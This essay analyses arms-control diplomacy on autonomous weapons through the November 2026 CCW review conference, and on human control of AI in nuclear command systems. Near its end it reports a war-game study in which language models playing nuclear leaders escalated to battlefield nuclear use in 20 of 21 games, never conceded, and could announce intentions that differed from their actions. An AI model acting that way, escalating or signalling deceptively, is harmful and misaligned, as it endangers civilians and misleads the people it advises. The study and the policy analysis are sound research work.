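The legal argument for human control is that the laws of war require judgements that depend on circumstances. Software may recognise a soldier with a rifle but miss that he is wounded or trying to surrender. In 1991 Iraqi soldiers waved white cloths at an unarmed American reconnaissance drone, and the sailors watching its video understood that they were surrendering. The ICRC finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which autonomous weapons aimed at people would not create a significant risk of unlawful killings. It also fears that police would adopt such weapons, although human rights law allows police to use force only as a last resort. Armed groups and criminals might acquire the weapons too.

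Autonomous weapons can also make it hard to hold any individual accountable. The drone might kill a lorry driver without the commander intending it, while the operator was out of radio contact and the programmers knew nothing of the mission. The state would still owe compensation if the attack was unlawful, but a court might be unable to convict anybody, because war crimes generally require intent or at least recklessness. Stop Killer Robots' *Statement on Box V* (2026) argues that meaningful accountability requires meaningful control.

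Defenders of these weapons can answer that a commander who launches one carelessly is guilty in the same way as one who shells a town carelessly. The draft supports this argument by stating that responsibility cannot pass to a machine. But a prosecutor would have to show what the commander could foresee, and a commander who used an unpredictable weapon could more easily claim to have foreseen nothing. The deleted predictability clause would therefore also have helped to hold people responsible.

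The argument from dignity, which Heyns raised in 2013, is that nobody should be killed unless a human has considered whether to kill them, however accurate the weapon. An obvious objection is that an artillery shell cannot consider this either, and its victims are no better off. Supporters answer that a gunner chose to fire the shell at somebody or something. This answer is persuasive when the shell is aimed at a known position, but less so when it is fired blindly into a forest. The dignity argument also cannot justify limits on a gun that shoots down missiles. It fits the ICRC's proposed ban on targeting people, although the drone in the morning would kill the launcher's crew without breaching that ban.

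### Replies from the opponents

Russia told the CCW's parties in September that autonomous weapons could significantly reduce the harm of war. The claim has some merit, because people under fire get frightened and misread information. In July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. The ship's computer had correctly recorded that the aircraft was climbing, but crew members reported that it was descending towards them. A machine also has no life to protect, so it could hold its fire longer than a soldier would.

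This argument supports using accurate weapons, but not using them without limits. The error rate of one in 10,000 in the earlier example might be lower than a tired soldier's, but the afternoon flight would still be reckless. If a weapon is more accurate, testing under a reliability rule should show it, and governments could then allow it to operate over a larger area or for longer. Yet Human Rights Watch named two states, Russia and the United States, over the removal of reliability from the text.

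Opponents also argue that existing law is enough. Russia sees no convincing reason for further restrictions and wants each state to choose its own methods of control. Türkiye joined the consensus on the understanding that the references to control created no new legal standard and did not require constant direct control of a weapon. The ban on indiscriminate attacks does apply to every weapon, including new ones. Detailed rules could also become outdated, or suggest that anything they don't mention is allowed.

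But the existing rules do not specify how long a weapon may search for a target or how large an area it may cover, so armies can apply them honestly and reach different answers. Austria fears "a myriad of national approaches". Although the laws of war already prohibited unnecessary suffering, the CCW's parties added a protocol in 1995 that specifically banned blinding lasers. The United States has proposed that governments voluntarily exchange information on how they apply the law to autonomous weapons. If governments had to say whether their own forces could fly the afternoon mission, their answers would show how far existing law has produced a common standard.

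## How the autonomous weapons talks have fared

Governments first discussed autonomous weapons under the CCW in May 2014, and more than twelve years later they have still not agreed to negotiate a treaty on them. They have kept renewing the talks, and each of the last few mandates has brought the expert group a little closer to writing an agreement. At the Seventh Review Conference, which ended on 21 November 2026, they told the group to produce "an instrument" by 2028 but did not decide whether it would be binding.

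### From informal talks to the failure of 2021

The informal talks consisted of one meeting a year until 2016, according to Digital Watch. The expert group that replaced them had to cancel its first session, planned for August 2017, because several governments had not paid their contributions. It met that November instead.

In 2019 the parties endorsed eleven guiding principles that the group had drafted. The principles confirm that the laws of war apply to autonomous weapons and that people remain responsible for decisions to use them. Under the principles, governments should also consider the risk that terrorists might acquire such weapons. The principles are not binding and set no limits for any particular weapon, which helps explain why both Russia and the United States could accept them.

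The group was then supposed to prepare something more detailed for the Sixth Review Conference in December 2021, but it could not agree on a report (Digital Watch, *Chair summary highlights GGE on LAWS’ work*). An account published by SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, attributes much of the failure to Russia, India and Cuba, which opposed most of the draft. The Belgian chair turned the draft into a summary under his sole responsibility, so it committed no government to anything. With little to build on, the review conference told the group to "consider proposals and elaborate, by consensus, possible measures" (decision quoted by the United Nations, 2022).

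In November 2023 the parties gave the group three years and the more definite task of formulating "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature" (United Nations, 2025). *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62* (Netherlands and You), a briefing by the Dutch mission in Geneva, calls this "a carefully crafted formula". Supporters of a treaty could treat the elements as a first draft, and opponents as material for voluntary guidelines. The group adopted its elements in September 2026, after the late deletions that Austria and others regretted.

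Meanwhile, the parties' own annual meetings had become very brief. The November 2025 meeting lasted 31 minutes and had no general debate, according to Reaching Critical Will.

### Votes in the General Assembly

In July 2023 Secretary-General António Guterres called on states to conclude a binding treaty on autonomous weapons by 2026. The treaty would ban weapons that function without human control and cannot comply with the laws of war, and regulate all other autonomous weapons. The Los Angeles Times describes 2026 as his deadline for starting negotiations. But Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, said Guterres had wanted states to finish the treaty by the end of 2026, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026).

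The General Assembly's First Committee has voted on resolutions about autonomous weapons every year since 2023. The resolutions have become more demanding, but the number of governments in favour has hardly changed.

| Year | For | Against | Abstained | Main request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 164 | 5 | 8 | A report by the Secretary-General on governments' views |
| 2024 | 161 | 3 | 13 | Informal consultations in New York, open to all states |
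| 2025 | 156 | 5 | 8 | Completion of the elements "with a view to future negotiation" |
| 2026 | 163 | 5 | 9 | That the CCW "advance to negotiations on an instrument" |

Stop Killer Robots (2025) quotes the 2025 wording, and *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026) quotes the 2026 wording. Magnus Løvold works for Lex International, a fund that supports a treaty. The full Assembly adopted the first three resolutions with 152, 166 and 164 votes in favour.

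The United States voted for the 2023 resolution but against those of 2025 and 2026. Russia, Belarus, Israel and North Korea also voted against the 2026 text. China, Iran and Saudi Arabia were among the nine states that abstained.

The 163 governments that voted for the 2026 resolution may not all want a treaty, because it mentions only "an instrument" and a government that prefers voluntary guidelines could vote for it. Campaigners have published several lower figures for support, but these measure different things. In early September, Human Rights Watch reported that 76 states supported moving to negotiations, including 70 of the CCW's 128 parties. In the middle of the November conference, Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states in favour of binding rules (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*). The highest figure, 130, appears in Løvold's *Cross-regional group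 of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks* (2026). It covers every country that has signalled support for a treaty, and must include at least two outside the CCW.

### Rival plans for the November conference

In October 2026 Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama formally proposed that the CCW negotiate a sixth protocol. They wanted the expert group to meet for 25 days in 2027 and submit a draft that year. Their proposal would have built on the elements from September and left the disputed points to the negotiators. It listed no prohibitions, which made it easier to support but postponed the argument over what the protocol would ban.

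On 23 October, Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador due to chair the conference's committee on the subject, circulated a slower version, with 30 days of negotiations over two years.

The United States rejected a protocol. In its working paper of 4 November, it argued that a non-binding text would be best because governments could revise it as technology changed and apply it without waiting for ratifications. It also argued that nobody had shown a need for new legal limits, and that autonomous functions could reduce the danger to civilians if armies used them properly. These arguments appear in 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026), a Japanese news report based on the conference documents. The seven states replied in a paper of 13 November that the group should deal with the remaining disagreements during negotiations rather than in another round of discussion.

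The table compares these proposals with the mandate that the parties finally adopted.

| Plan | Product | Deadline | Meeting days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven states | Protocol | Draft in 2027 | 25 |
| Schialer | Protocol | Draft in 2028 | 30 over two years |
| United States | Non-binding text | First version by the end of 2029, report in 2031 | 10 a year, or 50 over five years |
| Adopted mandate | "An instrument", legal nature open | Report in 2028 | 20 over two years |

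The parties chose Schialer's deadline and the American number of days a year, which gives the group fewer days in total than any of the three proposals would have.

### The dispute over the agenda

When the conference opened on 16 November, Russia objected to letting observers, including the European Union and campaign groups, take part in the debate, though its delegate promised "full, positive and constructive support". The parties could not adopt an agenda without Russia's agreement, and the conference president, Swiss ambassador Julien Thöni, halted proceedings before noon. He was still looking for a solution six hours later, according to The Straits Times' *Russia plunges UN killer robot talks into ‘procedural impasse’*.

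Diplomats had expected this. The day before, *Russian bid to sideline the EU threatens to derail AI weapons treaty* (Løvold, 2026) reported that Russia would probably challenge the long-standing practice of letting observer organisations speak. Russia had used a similar objection in 2024 to force that year's meeting into informal sessions. Campaigners suspected that it wanted to avoid criticism of its alleged use of autonomous weapons in Ukraine.

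The parties never adopted an agenda or rules of procedure, so they could not formally review how the CCW and its existing protocols were working, which is a review conference's ordinary task. They also left out the opening part of their final declaration. According to 日本時事新聞, the final report does not name the governments that objected. Nakamitsu said she was disappointed that the parties had missed this review at a time of growing conflict and civilian casualties.

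The talks continued behind closed doors, without several states that have not joined the CCW, including Egypt, which signed the convention but never ratified it. On the last day, Egypt's delegation shouted at the conference president in protest, according to Antena 3's *Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici*, a Romanian report that repeats The Guardian's reporting.

### The last night

Early in the week, a clear majority backed Schialer's draft. Løvold (2026) describes how the wording then changed in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*. He probably relied on people who took part, since the meetings were closed.

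| Time | What the group would do | What it would produce |
|---|---|---|
| Schialer's draft, 23 October | Negotiate | A protocol |
| Thursday evening | "Negotiate" or "consider and formulate" | A protocol or an "instrument or instruments" |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate | A "framework protocol" |
| Saturday, about 2.00 | "Negotiate, by consensus" | "An instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" |
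| Saturday, by 3.30 | "Elaborate, by consensus" | "An instrument" |

Hardly anyone seemed to know what a "framework protocol" was, because the CCW is already a framework convention. During the evening the majority abandoned it for an ordinary protocol, and then for an instrument with both binding and non-binding provisions that governments would presume to be a protocol. Later they dropped that presumption too. The idea of combining binding and non-binding provisions may have come from France, which was trying to win support for such a combination, according to Head Topics' *Russia Blocks UN Killer Robots Treaty as Geneva Talks Collapse*.

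By two in the morning, the text no longer promised a treaty, but Russia reportedly still rejected both "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions". Its head of delegation was said to have no instructions from Moscow to accept any negotiations. According to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*, Thöni confirmed to reporters that some delegations had objected to the word "negotiate", but the report does not say that he named them. The Guardian also attributed the failure to Russian objections, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026).

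### What "elaborate" means in law

In the final report, the key instruction to the expert group is "to elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". To elaborate a text is to work it out in detail, but neither "elaborate" nor "negotiate" has a fixed definition in treaty law, and a government that negotiates a treaty is free to reject the result. Governments have used "elaborate" for treaties before. In 2019 the General Assembly set up a committee to "elaborate" a convention on cybercrime, which the Assembly adopted in 2024.

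The cybercrime committee knew it was writing a convention, whereas the CCW's expert group is working on "an instrument", which could be a protocol, a declaration or a set of guidelines. The mandate is legally weak mainly because of the word "instrument". A mandate to "negotiate an instrument", like the one on the screen at two in the morning, would not have guaranteed a treaty either.

The CCW's earlier mandates to negotiate had mixed results. In December 2002 the parties told a group to negotiate "an instrument" on explosive remnants of war, such as unexploded shells, and within a year they adopted a binding protocol. In 2007 they agreed to negotiate a proposal on cluster munitions, but abandoned the effort in 2011.

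The verb still mattered politically, evidently enough for Russia to spend a night arguing over it. Once negotiations have begun, a government that refuses every rule has to explain why it is blocking the talks. Under the new mandate, it can say the group is still considering what kind of document to write.

Losing the phrase "prohibitions and restrictions" may do more damage. The CCW's full name begins "Convention on Prohibitions or Restrictions on the Use of Certain Conventional Weapons", and its protocols on particular weapons usually contain rules of that kind. The group must now spell out how the laws of war apply to autonomous weapons and how states can put them into practice. It must also consider whether states need to codify and develop those laws, but a government could answer no and still be working within the mandate.

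The group will meet on 1–5 March and from 30 August to 3 September 2027, and for another ten days in 2028. It must then recommend what legal form the text should take, including whether the parties should adopt it as a "binding protocol". A treaty in 2028 would require consensus three times: in the group on the text, in the group on the recommendation, and among the CCW's parties on adopting the protocol.

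### Who resisted binding rules

News reports differ on which governments besides Russia opposed a treaty. Khaama Press, relaying Reuters, names the United States and Israel as well. Antena 3 relays a Guardian report that the American delegates were reluctant to accept a binding treaty. But diplomats told the Guardian that the Americans had looked for a way to reach consensus, while Russia had obstructed the talks in bad faith.

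The two accounts of the United States are compatible. Its working paper and its October vote clearly show that it opposed binding rules. But Løvold attributes the final refusal to accept the word "negotiate" at the conference to Russia alone, although he blames both countries in his headline. Nobody has shown that the United States would have blocked a mandate to negotiate if Russia had accepted one.

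Israel's vote against the October resolution supports Reuters' description, but it does not show how actively Israel resisted a treaty in Geneva. The detailed accounts of the last night do not mention Israel.

China's position is harder to establish. The Guardian counted China and Iran among the states that supported a new protocol or were open to one, yet both had abstained in October. In The Straits Times, the French researcher Laure de Roucy-Rochegonde calls China's position a "carefully cultivated ambiguity". China told the expert group in 2022 that governments should ban "unacceptable" autonomous weapons, but its definition covered only weapons that could not be switched off once launched and could learn beyond what people expected. China could therefore support a protocol that would ban few, if any, of the weapons armies are likely to build.

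The Guardian's account of Europe appears contradictory. According to Antena 3, European and NATO states supported a protocol or were open to one, but Britain, France and Germany opposed binding rules and wanted a voluntary agreement. Earlier statements help to separate these three countries:

- France and Germany joined 40 other states in September 2025 in saying that they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the group's draft, as Article 36's *UK stays mute as France, Germany and 40 more states agree* reports. Both also signed a joint working paper that November, which the United Nations (2025) published.
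- Britain did not join that statement. It had earlier put forward a proposal with the United States, Australia, Canada, Japan and South Korea, according to Stop Killer Robots.

Britain therefore fits the description of an opponent better than France or Germany does. Japan, which the newspaper put in the same group, also fits it. In 2024 the Japanese government told the UN that it wanted effective rules rather than legally binding ones. France prefers a mixture of binding and non-binding provisions, which may explain why reporters placed it on both sides. The 42 states had declared only that they were ready to negotiate "an instrument", which does not commit them to accepting a treaty.

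### Achievement or delay

Nakamitsu called the mandate a "significant achievement" and said that the way to a binding treaty was "still open". The mandate does go further than earlier ones. The parties asked the group for possible measures in 2021, for elements of an instrument in 2023, and now for the instrument itself. They also formally endorsed the September elements, so the group has a text to start from. The United States wanted a five-year process ending in a non-binding document, but it got neither the five years nor a decision that the document would be non-binding.

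Campaigners criticised the mandate for falling short of what most governments had wanted. Stop Killer Robots called it "watered-down", and Beatrice Fihn, the founder of Lex International, said it amounted to "pushing the can down the road for two more years". The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity but thought the large majority in favour of negotiations had sent a strong signal. The Brazilian ambassador, Frederico Meyer, whose government had co-sponsored the seven-state plan, said technology was moving faster than diplomacy.

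The campaigners have the stronger case about the likely result. The mandate does not make it harder for one government to block a treaty in 2028 than it was in 2026. A government could also renew the objection to observers at any meeting, and the group has only 20 days to negotiate a text on which governments have disagreed for years. Russia would not accept even the verb, and the United States has moved further away from a treaty since 2023.

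The CCW has produced law before. Its parties adopted the protocol on explosive remnants of war in 2003, under a mandate that also left the word "instrument" undefined. This contradicts The Guardian's statement, as reported in Bot Mutiny, that the convention had not passed any new laws on weapons in 30 years. But Russia and the United States both accepted the 2003 protocol, whose main duties concern clearing up after a war and not how armies fight.

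Under Article 8 of the CCW, the majority could probably also convene a conference to negotiate a new protocol without Russia's agreement, but Russia could attend and block the result. Any party can propose a protocol, and Stop Killer Robots (2026) calculates that 65 parties would be enough to convene negotiations open to all states. By September, 70 parties supported negotiations. However, Article 8 requires states to adopt a new protocol in the same way as the convention itself, which they adopted by consensus in 1980.

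The talks will therefore most likely produce a non-binding text in 2028 that mostly explains existing law. It could still help armies that want to apply the law carefully, especially if it includes the practical guidance that Panama found missing in September. An early indication will come in March 2027, when treaty supporters can try to put "prohibitions and restrictions" back into the text.

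## Human control over nuclear weapons

A CCW protocol on autonomous weapons would not apply to nuclear forces, because the convention covers only conventional weapons. Governments have addressed AI in nuclear forces through a few short pledges and one General Assembly resolution, none legally binding. These texts all concern human control but differ over what people must control. This matters because AI could be used in the process leading to a launch order well before anyone decides to fire.

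### From detection to launch

Suppose a country's satellites detect what look like missiles rising from a rival's territory. An intercontinental missile needs about 30 minutes to reach its target, and one fired from a nearby submarine may need only 10 to 15. In that time the country's nuclear command and control system would go through six steps.

1. **Detection.** Infrared satellites register the heat of the rocket engines, and ground radars later pick up the missiles themselves. AI could find a faint signal among background noise or combine data from many sensors into one picture.
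2. **Assessment.** Officers at a warning centre judge whether the signal is an attack and how large it is. A model could estimate the chance that the signal is real and predict where the missiles will land.
3. **Advice.** Military advisers brief the leader and present the possible responses. AI could draft the briefing, compare the options or recommend one.
4. **Decision.** The leader decides whether to use nuclear weapons. In the United States the president can do this alone. A machine could take over this step only if a government let it.
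5. **Transmission.** The armed forces confirm that the order is genuine and send it to the crews in code. AI could route the message around damaged links.
6. **Launch.** The crews check the code and fire. Software could replace them, or steer the weapon afterwards.

Threat detection is the main function of AI in these systems, according to the *Framework for Responsible Use of AI in the Nuclear Domain* (2025) by the Future of Life Institute and the Strategic Foresight Group, a think tank in Mumbai. American nuclear forces already use AI for some of this work. In March 2026 their commander said AI and machine learning were "now integral" to his command's mission because they help it interpret vast streams of data. Daryl Kimball quoted him that July in the Arms Control Association speech *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026). Interpreting data is part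 of detection and assessment, and perhaps of advice.

### The pledges, word by word

In July 2022 the United States, Britain and France submitted a working paper to a conference on the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). Its main promise is to keep "human control and involvement" in every action "critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions" on nuclear use (quoted in Su, Chernavskikh and Wan, *Advancing Governance at the Nexus of Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, 2025). "Informing" covers detection, assessment and advice, and "executing" covers transmission and launch. The promise describes the decision itself only as "sovereign", so the three governments took for granted that a person would make it.

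The word "critical" is weak because a government could decide that sorting satellite data is routine work and leave it entirely to a machine. "Involvement" adds little, since an officer who only watches a screen is involved. In another paragraph, the paper promises procedures that give leaders enough time to gather information and consider what to do in a crisis. That paragraph does not mention AI, but faster machines could take that time away.

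Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed on a much narrower statement in Lima on 16 November 2024, stressing the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". This covers only the fourth step, so either country could automate its warning centres and let a model write the president's briefing without contradicting the statement. The statement is important because China had not joined the 2022 paper, and American officials had been urging it to make a similar commitment.

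The UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (resolution 80/23, 2025) has the widest scope. It "demands" human control and oversight of the command, control and communications systems of nuclear weapons, including those that use AI. It also urges nuclear-weapon states to publish policies under which these systems "will not autonomously initiate decisions on the use of nuclear weapons". "Demands" is unusually strong for a text that can only recommend. "Oversight" is vaguer, because it could include a supervisor reading a monthly report on a warning system.

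The table shows the most natural reading of each text. No government has published an official interpretation that settles the doubtful cases.

| Step | 2022 paper | Biden-Xi statement | Resolution 80/23 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | Yes, if "critical" to informing the decision | No | Yes, if sensors count as part of the command system |
| Assessment | Yes, on the same condition | No | Yes |
| Advice | Yes, on the same condition | No | Probably |
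| Decision | Implied | Yes | Yes |
| Transmission | Yes, if "critical" to executing the decision | No | Yes |
| Launch | Yes, on the same condition | Not expressly | Yes for the order to fire; doubtful for the weapon's flight |

The United States included the 2022 wording in the first version of a political declaration on military AI in February 2023. Su and colleagues recount that it removed the wording before opening the declaration to other states that November, because consultations with allies suggested that the subject needed "much more discussion". The wording returned in September 2024 in the Blueprint for Action, a non-binding text from a summit on military AI in Seoul. More than 60 countries endorsed the Blueprint, including the United States, Britain, France and Pakistan. China attended the summit but did not endorse the text.

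None of these pledges covers AI outside the command system that could make nuclear use more likely. Su and colleagues give the example of AI that tracks mobile missile launchers so that conventional missiles can destroy them. The Future of Life Institute thinks this would affect China most, because China relies on moving its launchers to hide them. A government that feared losing its nuclear weapons early in a conventional war might use them sooner, and a human would make that decision.

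### How the nuclear-armed states voted

Mexico proposed the draft of resolution 80/23 in autumn 2025. Concern had spread well beyond the usual disarmament campaigners, and Reaching Critical Will's *First Committee Monitor, Vol. 23, No. 4* quotes Mozambique's warning that "most of today's safeguards predate the age of algorithmic warfare". *First Committee Monitor, Vol. 23, No. 6* records that the First Committee approved the draft by 115 votes to 8, with 44 abstentions. The full Assembly adopted it on 1 December by 118 votes to 9, again with 44 abstentions. The United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025) names the nine opponents, six of which have nuclear weapons. The other three nuclear-armed states abstained, according to RSIS (2026), a school of international studies in Singapore.

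| State | 2022 paper | Biden-Xi statement | Seoul blueprint, 2024 | Resolution 80/23 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Yes | Yes | Yes | Against |
| Britain | Yes | No | Yes | Against |
| France | Yes | No | Yes | Against |
| Russia | No | No | No | Against |
| China | No | Yes | No | Abstained |
| India | No | No | No | Abstained |
| Pakistan | No | No | Yes | Abstained |
| Israel | No | No | No | Against |
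| North Korea | No | No | No | Against |

The American, British and French votes look odd because the resolution's preamble takes note of pledges that all three countries had made. On the same day, the Assembly adopted a companion resolution on military AI in general. Britain and France neither opposed it nor abstained, so they were not simply refusing to discuss military AI at the UN. The United States and Russia voted against both resolutions.

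The wording suggests two reasons. First, the resolution's demand applies to the whole command system, while the 2022 paper leaves governments to judge which actions are critical. Second, the resolution calls nuclear disarmament the only absolute guarantee against nuclear use and refers four times to the period "pending the total elimination of nuclear weapons". A government that intends to keep its arsenal could agree with all the provisions on AI and still reject the language on disarmament. If that is the obstacle, a text without that language might win over Britain and France, though Mexico and its co-sponsors would give up something they care about.

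RSIS's *Global Governance of the AI Nuclear Nexus* (2026) still considers the resolution useful as a basis for further talks. *The UNGA Blueprint on AI in NC3*, from the Indian think tank ORF, is more sceptical, describing the resolution as limited by rivalry, uneven commitments and the divide between states with and without nuclear weapons.

### The conference and the summit of 2026

The next opportunity was the NPT review conference in New York in spring 2026. All five permanent members of the Security Council are parties to the treaty, and three of them had made their pledge at the previous conference. But review conferences decide by consensus, and this one ended in May without an agreed outcome, as the two before it had. Perry World House (2026), a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, reports that the chair cut the draft down to the treaty's most basic principles but still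 could not get agreement. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, had expired in February.

Resolution 80/23 put the use of AI in nuclear command on the Assembly's agenda for the session that began in September 2026. Its supporters can propose a successor at that session, but no one is obliged to. In October the First Committee adopted a Japan-led resolution on nuclear disarmament, with 150 states in favour, 7 against and 25 abstaining. China and Russia voted against it, and the United States and France abstained. Jiji Press' *U.N. Panel Adopts Japan-Led Nuke Abolition Resolution* (2026) mentions the failed treaty conference but not AI.

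Xi, Vladimir Putin and Donald Trump then agreed to a joint declaration in Shenzhen on 19 November. Its official text, Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), has four points and does not mention AI. The last point reaffirms that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought", a sentence that Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev first used in 1985, and says that the three countries will hold a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. They could discuss AI there, but Russia has not committed to doing so. According to the American account of their talks, Trump and Xi separately agreed to keep people involved in major military actions, but that understanding does not include Putin.

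### The false alarm of 1983

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer at the warning centre south of Moscow, told his superiors that it was a false alarm. He did not believe the Americans would start a nuclear war with five missiles, the satellite system was new, and the ground radars showed nothing. Investigators later concluded that sunlight reflected from high clouds had caused the false alarm.

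The common claim that Petrov prevented a nuclear war may be too strong, because his superiors could also have waited for radar confirmation. But it was a dangerous time for a mistake. Relations with Washington were very bad, and less than four weeks earlier a Soviet fighter had shot down a South Korean airliner with 269 people on board.

Petrov worked at the assessment step and had no authority to launch weapons. A government could replace his post with software, leave the launch decision to its president and still comply with the Biden-Xi statement. The president would then receive a report of five incoming missiles without anyone having asked why there were only five. The 2022 paper gives a post like Petrov's more protection because his judgement was critical to informing a decision.

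A person who joins the decision only at the end also has very little time. Suppose a leader must decide within 12 minutes of the first signal. If officers need five minutes to assess it and three to brief the leader, the leader has four left. If AI does the assessment in one minute, the leader has eight. This is a serious argument for using AI in warning systems, and the Future of Life Institute accepts it. But the extra minutes are easily lost if both sides use AI to act faster. Neither then gains an advantage, and both may have to leave more to machines. Kimball worries that speed will also weaken human oversight of the war plans from which leaders choose. In New York in November, the Mexican diplomat Braulio Fausto granted that AI could identify threats more accurately, but feared that its speed would leave less room for deliberation and for calming a crisis (Karim 2026, *Experts Warn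 Against AI Risks, Rising Defense Budgets on Nuclear Weapons*).

People also tend to trust machines that are usually right, as the Patriot crew did when it shot down a British jet in 2003. It helped Petrov to know that his satellites were unproven. A false warning would be much harder to reject if it came from a system that had worked perfectly for ten years.

Even if every government banned AI from the decision to launch nuclear weapons, officials could still use it to gather and condense material for the leader's briefing, which might leave out important information. A summary might report five launches with high confidence but omit that radar had detected none. The leader would be free to disagree but would have no reason to. The Future of Life Institute proposes comparing the output of any such system with another source, and physically separating the launch command from the computers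 used for warning and advice. That separation would prevent a faulty model from firing a missile, but someone could still decide to fire one because of the model's output.

### What an alarm is worth

A very accurate detector of nuclear attacks can still be wrong almost every time it raises an alarm, because attacks are so rare. As an invented example, suppose the chance of an attack on a given day is 1 in 100,000. The detector catches 99 per cent of attacks and raises a false alarm on 0.1 per cent of days without one.

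In 100,000 days, or about 274 years, there would be one attack, which the detector would almost certainly catch. There would also be about 100 false alarms, roughly one every three years. So only about one alarm in 100 would be real. Written out, the chance of an attack after an alarm is:

(0.00001 × 0.99) ÷ (0.00001 × 0.99 + 0.99999 × 0.001) ≈ 0.0098, or about 1 per cent.

The result changes a great deal with the circumstances. Each row of the next table changes one thing and keeps the other figures.

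| Situation | Chance that the attack is real |
|---|---|
| One alarm | 1% |
| The detector raises ten times fewer false alarms | 9% |
| A crisis has raised the daily chance of attack to 1 in 1,000 | 50% |
| Another, fully independent detector also raises an alarm | 91% |
| The other detector repeats half of the first one's false alarms | 2% |
| The other detector works independently and sees nothing | 0.01% |

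Better AI would help, but even with a tenfold improvement, nine in ten alarms would still be false. An independent check helps far more, which is why the United States wants both satellites and radars to confirm an attack. The last row matches Petrov's situation, in which satellites reported missiles that the radars could not detect.

AI could remove this independence without anyone noticing. If one model combines the satellite and radar data, or if two models were trained on the same examples, both channels may make the same mistake. An adviser who sees two alarms and treats them as independent evidence would believe that an attack was 91 per cent likely when the true figure was 2 per cent. A rule requiring separate systems for separate sensors would address this error, but a rule requiring a person to approve the launch would not.

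The crisis row shows that the calculation depends on a political judgement about how likely an attack was before the alarm. An alarm that is probably false in a quiet year could have an even chance of being real during a war. Nobody can measure that prior likelihood, and no detector has ever been used during a real nuclear missile attack. Developers have to train and test their systems on missile tests, space launches and artificial data. The Future of Life Institute warns that a model may behave unpredictably when reality differs from its training, so the 99 per cent figure would also be a guess.

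### Language models in a simulated crisis

For *AI Arms and Influence*, published in February 2026, Kenneth Payne of King's College London had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers against one another in 21 games. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, announced an intention and chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. The actions ranged from complete surrender through conventional fighting to all-out nuclear war. Some games had a deadline. Payne also built in random accidents, which made an action more severe than the model had chosen.

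Models used nuclear weapons on the battlefield in 20 of the 21 games (95 per cent), but all-out nuclear war was rare. They sometimes reduced the violence, but none ever made a concession or withdrew, even when losing badly. Threats provoked the opponent more often than they made it back down. GPT-5.2 was cautious and did poorly in games without a deadline, but became far more aggressive when time was running out. This finding is the most relevant to nuclear command, because a real warning also comes with a deadline.

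The games do not show how likely a nuclear war would be with AI in command. There were only 21 of them, and different instructions might have produced different behaviour. The menu offered nuclear strikes on every turn, which may have made them seem like ordinary moves. Losing a city in a game also had no real consequences for the models. Payne did not have people play the same games, so it is unclear how much calmer they would have been. Developers have since released newer models. Payne also doubts that any government would hand the decision to a machine.

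His results are more useful as a warning about taking advice from models. A staff officer who asked such a model for options might get a well-argued list that left out every concession. A list like that would have omitted the secret promise to remove American missiles from Turkey, which helped end the Cuban missile crisis.

### Why nuclear states resist binding text

Perry World House observes that governments find it fairly easy to disavow an algorithm that launches weapons by itself. However, they have made no formal commitment to renounce one. The Future of Life Institute lists several likely obstacles to an agreement. Its paper draws on a dialogue held between 2022 and 2024 among experts from China, France, Russia, Britain and the United States, so the list reflects what these experts expected, not official positions.

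The first objection is secrecy, because nuclear command systems are among a state's most closely guarded and details about their software could help an enemy attack them. This is a good reason not to publish the software, but it does not justify refusing a rule on who makes which judgement. Britain, France and the United States have already described the human role publicly without revealing how their sensors work, and resolution 80/23 asks states to share information only "without prejudice to national security".

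Governments may also be unsure what they would give up by banning AI in warning systems. Computers have processed warning data since the Cold War, and nobody has drawn a clear line between that automation and AI, so a ban could outlaw equipment that everyone considers safe. Negotiators could avoid this problem by defining what a person must be able to do, whatever software the system uses. For example, they might require that an officer be able to see each sensor's data separately and to reject an alarm.

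Competition between governments is a harder objection to answer, because none wants to accept a limit that its rivals ignore, and many would like to keep their options open while the technology is new. Perry World House thinks people overstate how hard it is to regulate such fast-changing technology, because armed forces absorb new technology slowly and a rule agreed now would stay relevant for years. That argument is convincing for satellites and missiles, which stay in service for decades, but less so for advice from AI, since a staff officer could start using a new language model in an afternoon.

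A government that fears a strike on its capital may also see a strict rule on human control as a threat to backup systems that help deter such a strike. In the 1980s the Soviet Union built one such system, Perimeter, to allow it to retaliate even if an attack had killed its leaders. According to most accounts, the leadership had to activate the system in a crisis. If sensors then registered nuclear explosions and contact with the high command was lost, a small crew in a bunker could order the launch. Designers reportedly considered a version without the crew.

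Perimeter's crew shows that a state can prepare to retaliate after its government is destroyed and still keep a person in the process. Britain does so with handwritten letters in which each prime minister tells submarine commanders what to do in that case. The Biden-Xi wording would not clearly rule out a fully automatic Perimeter, because a government could argue that its leader had made "the decision" by switching the system on. A binding text would have to specify whether a person must decide after the attack has begun.

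### What other states could check

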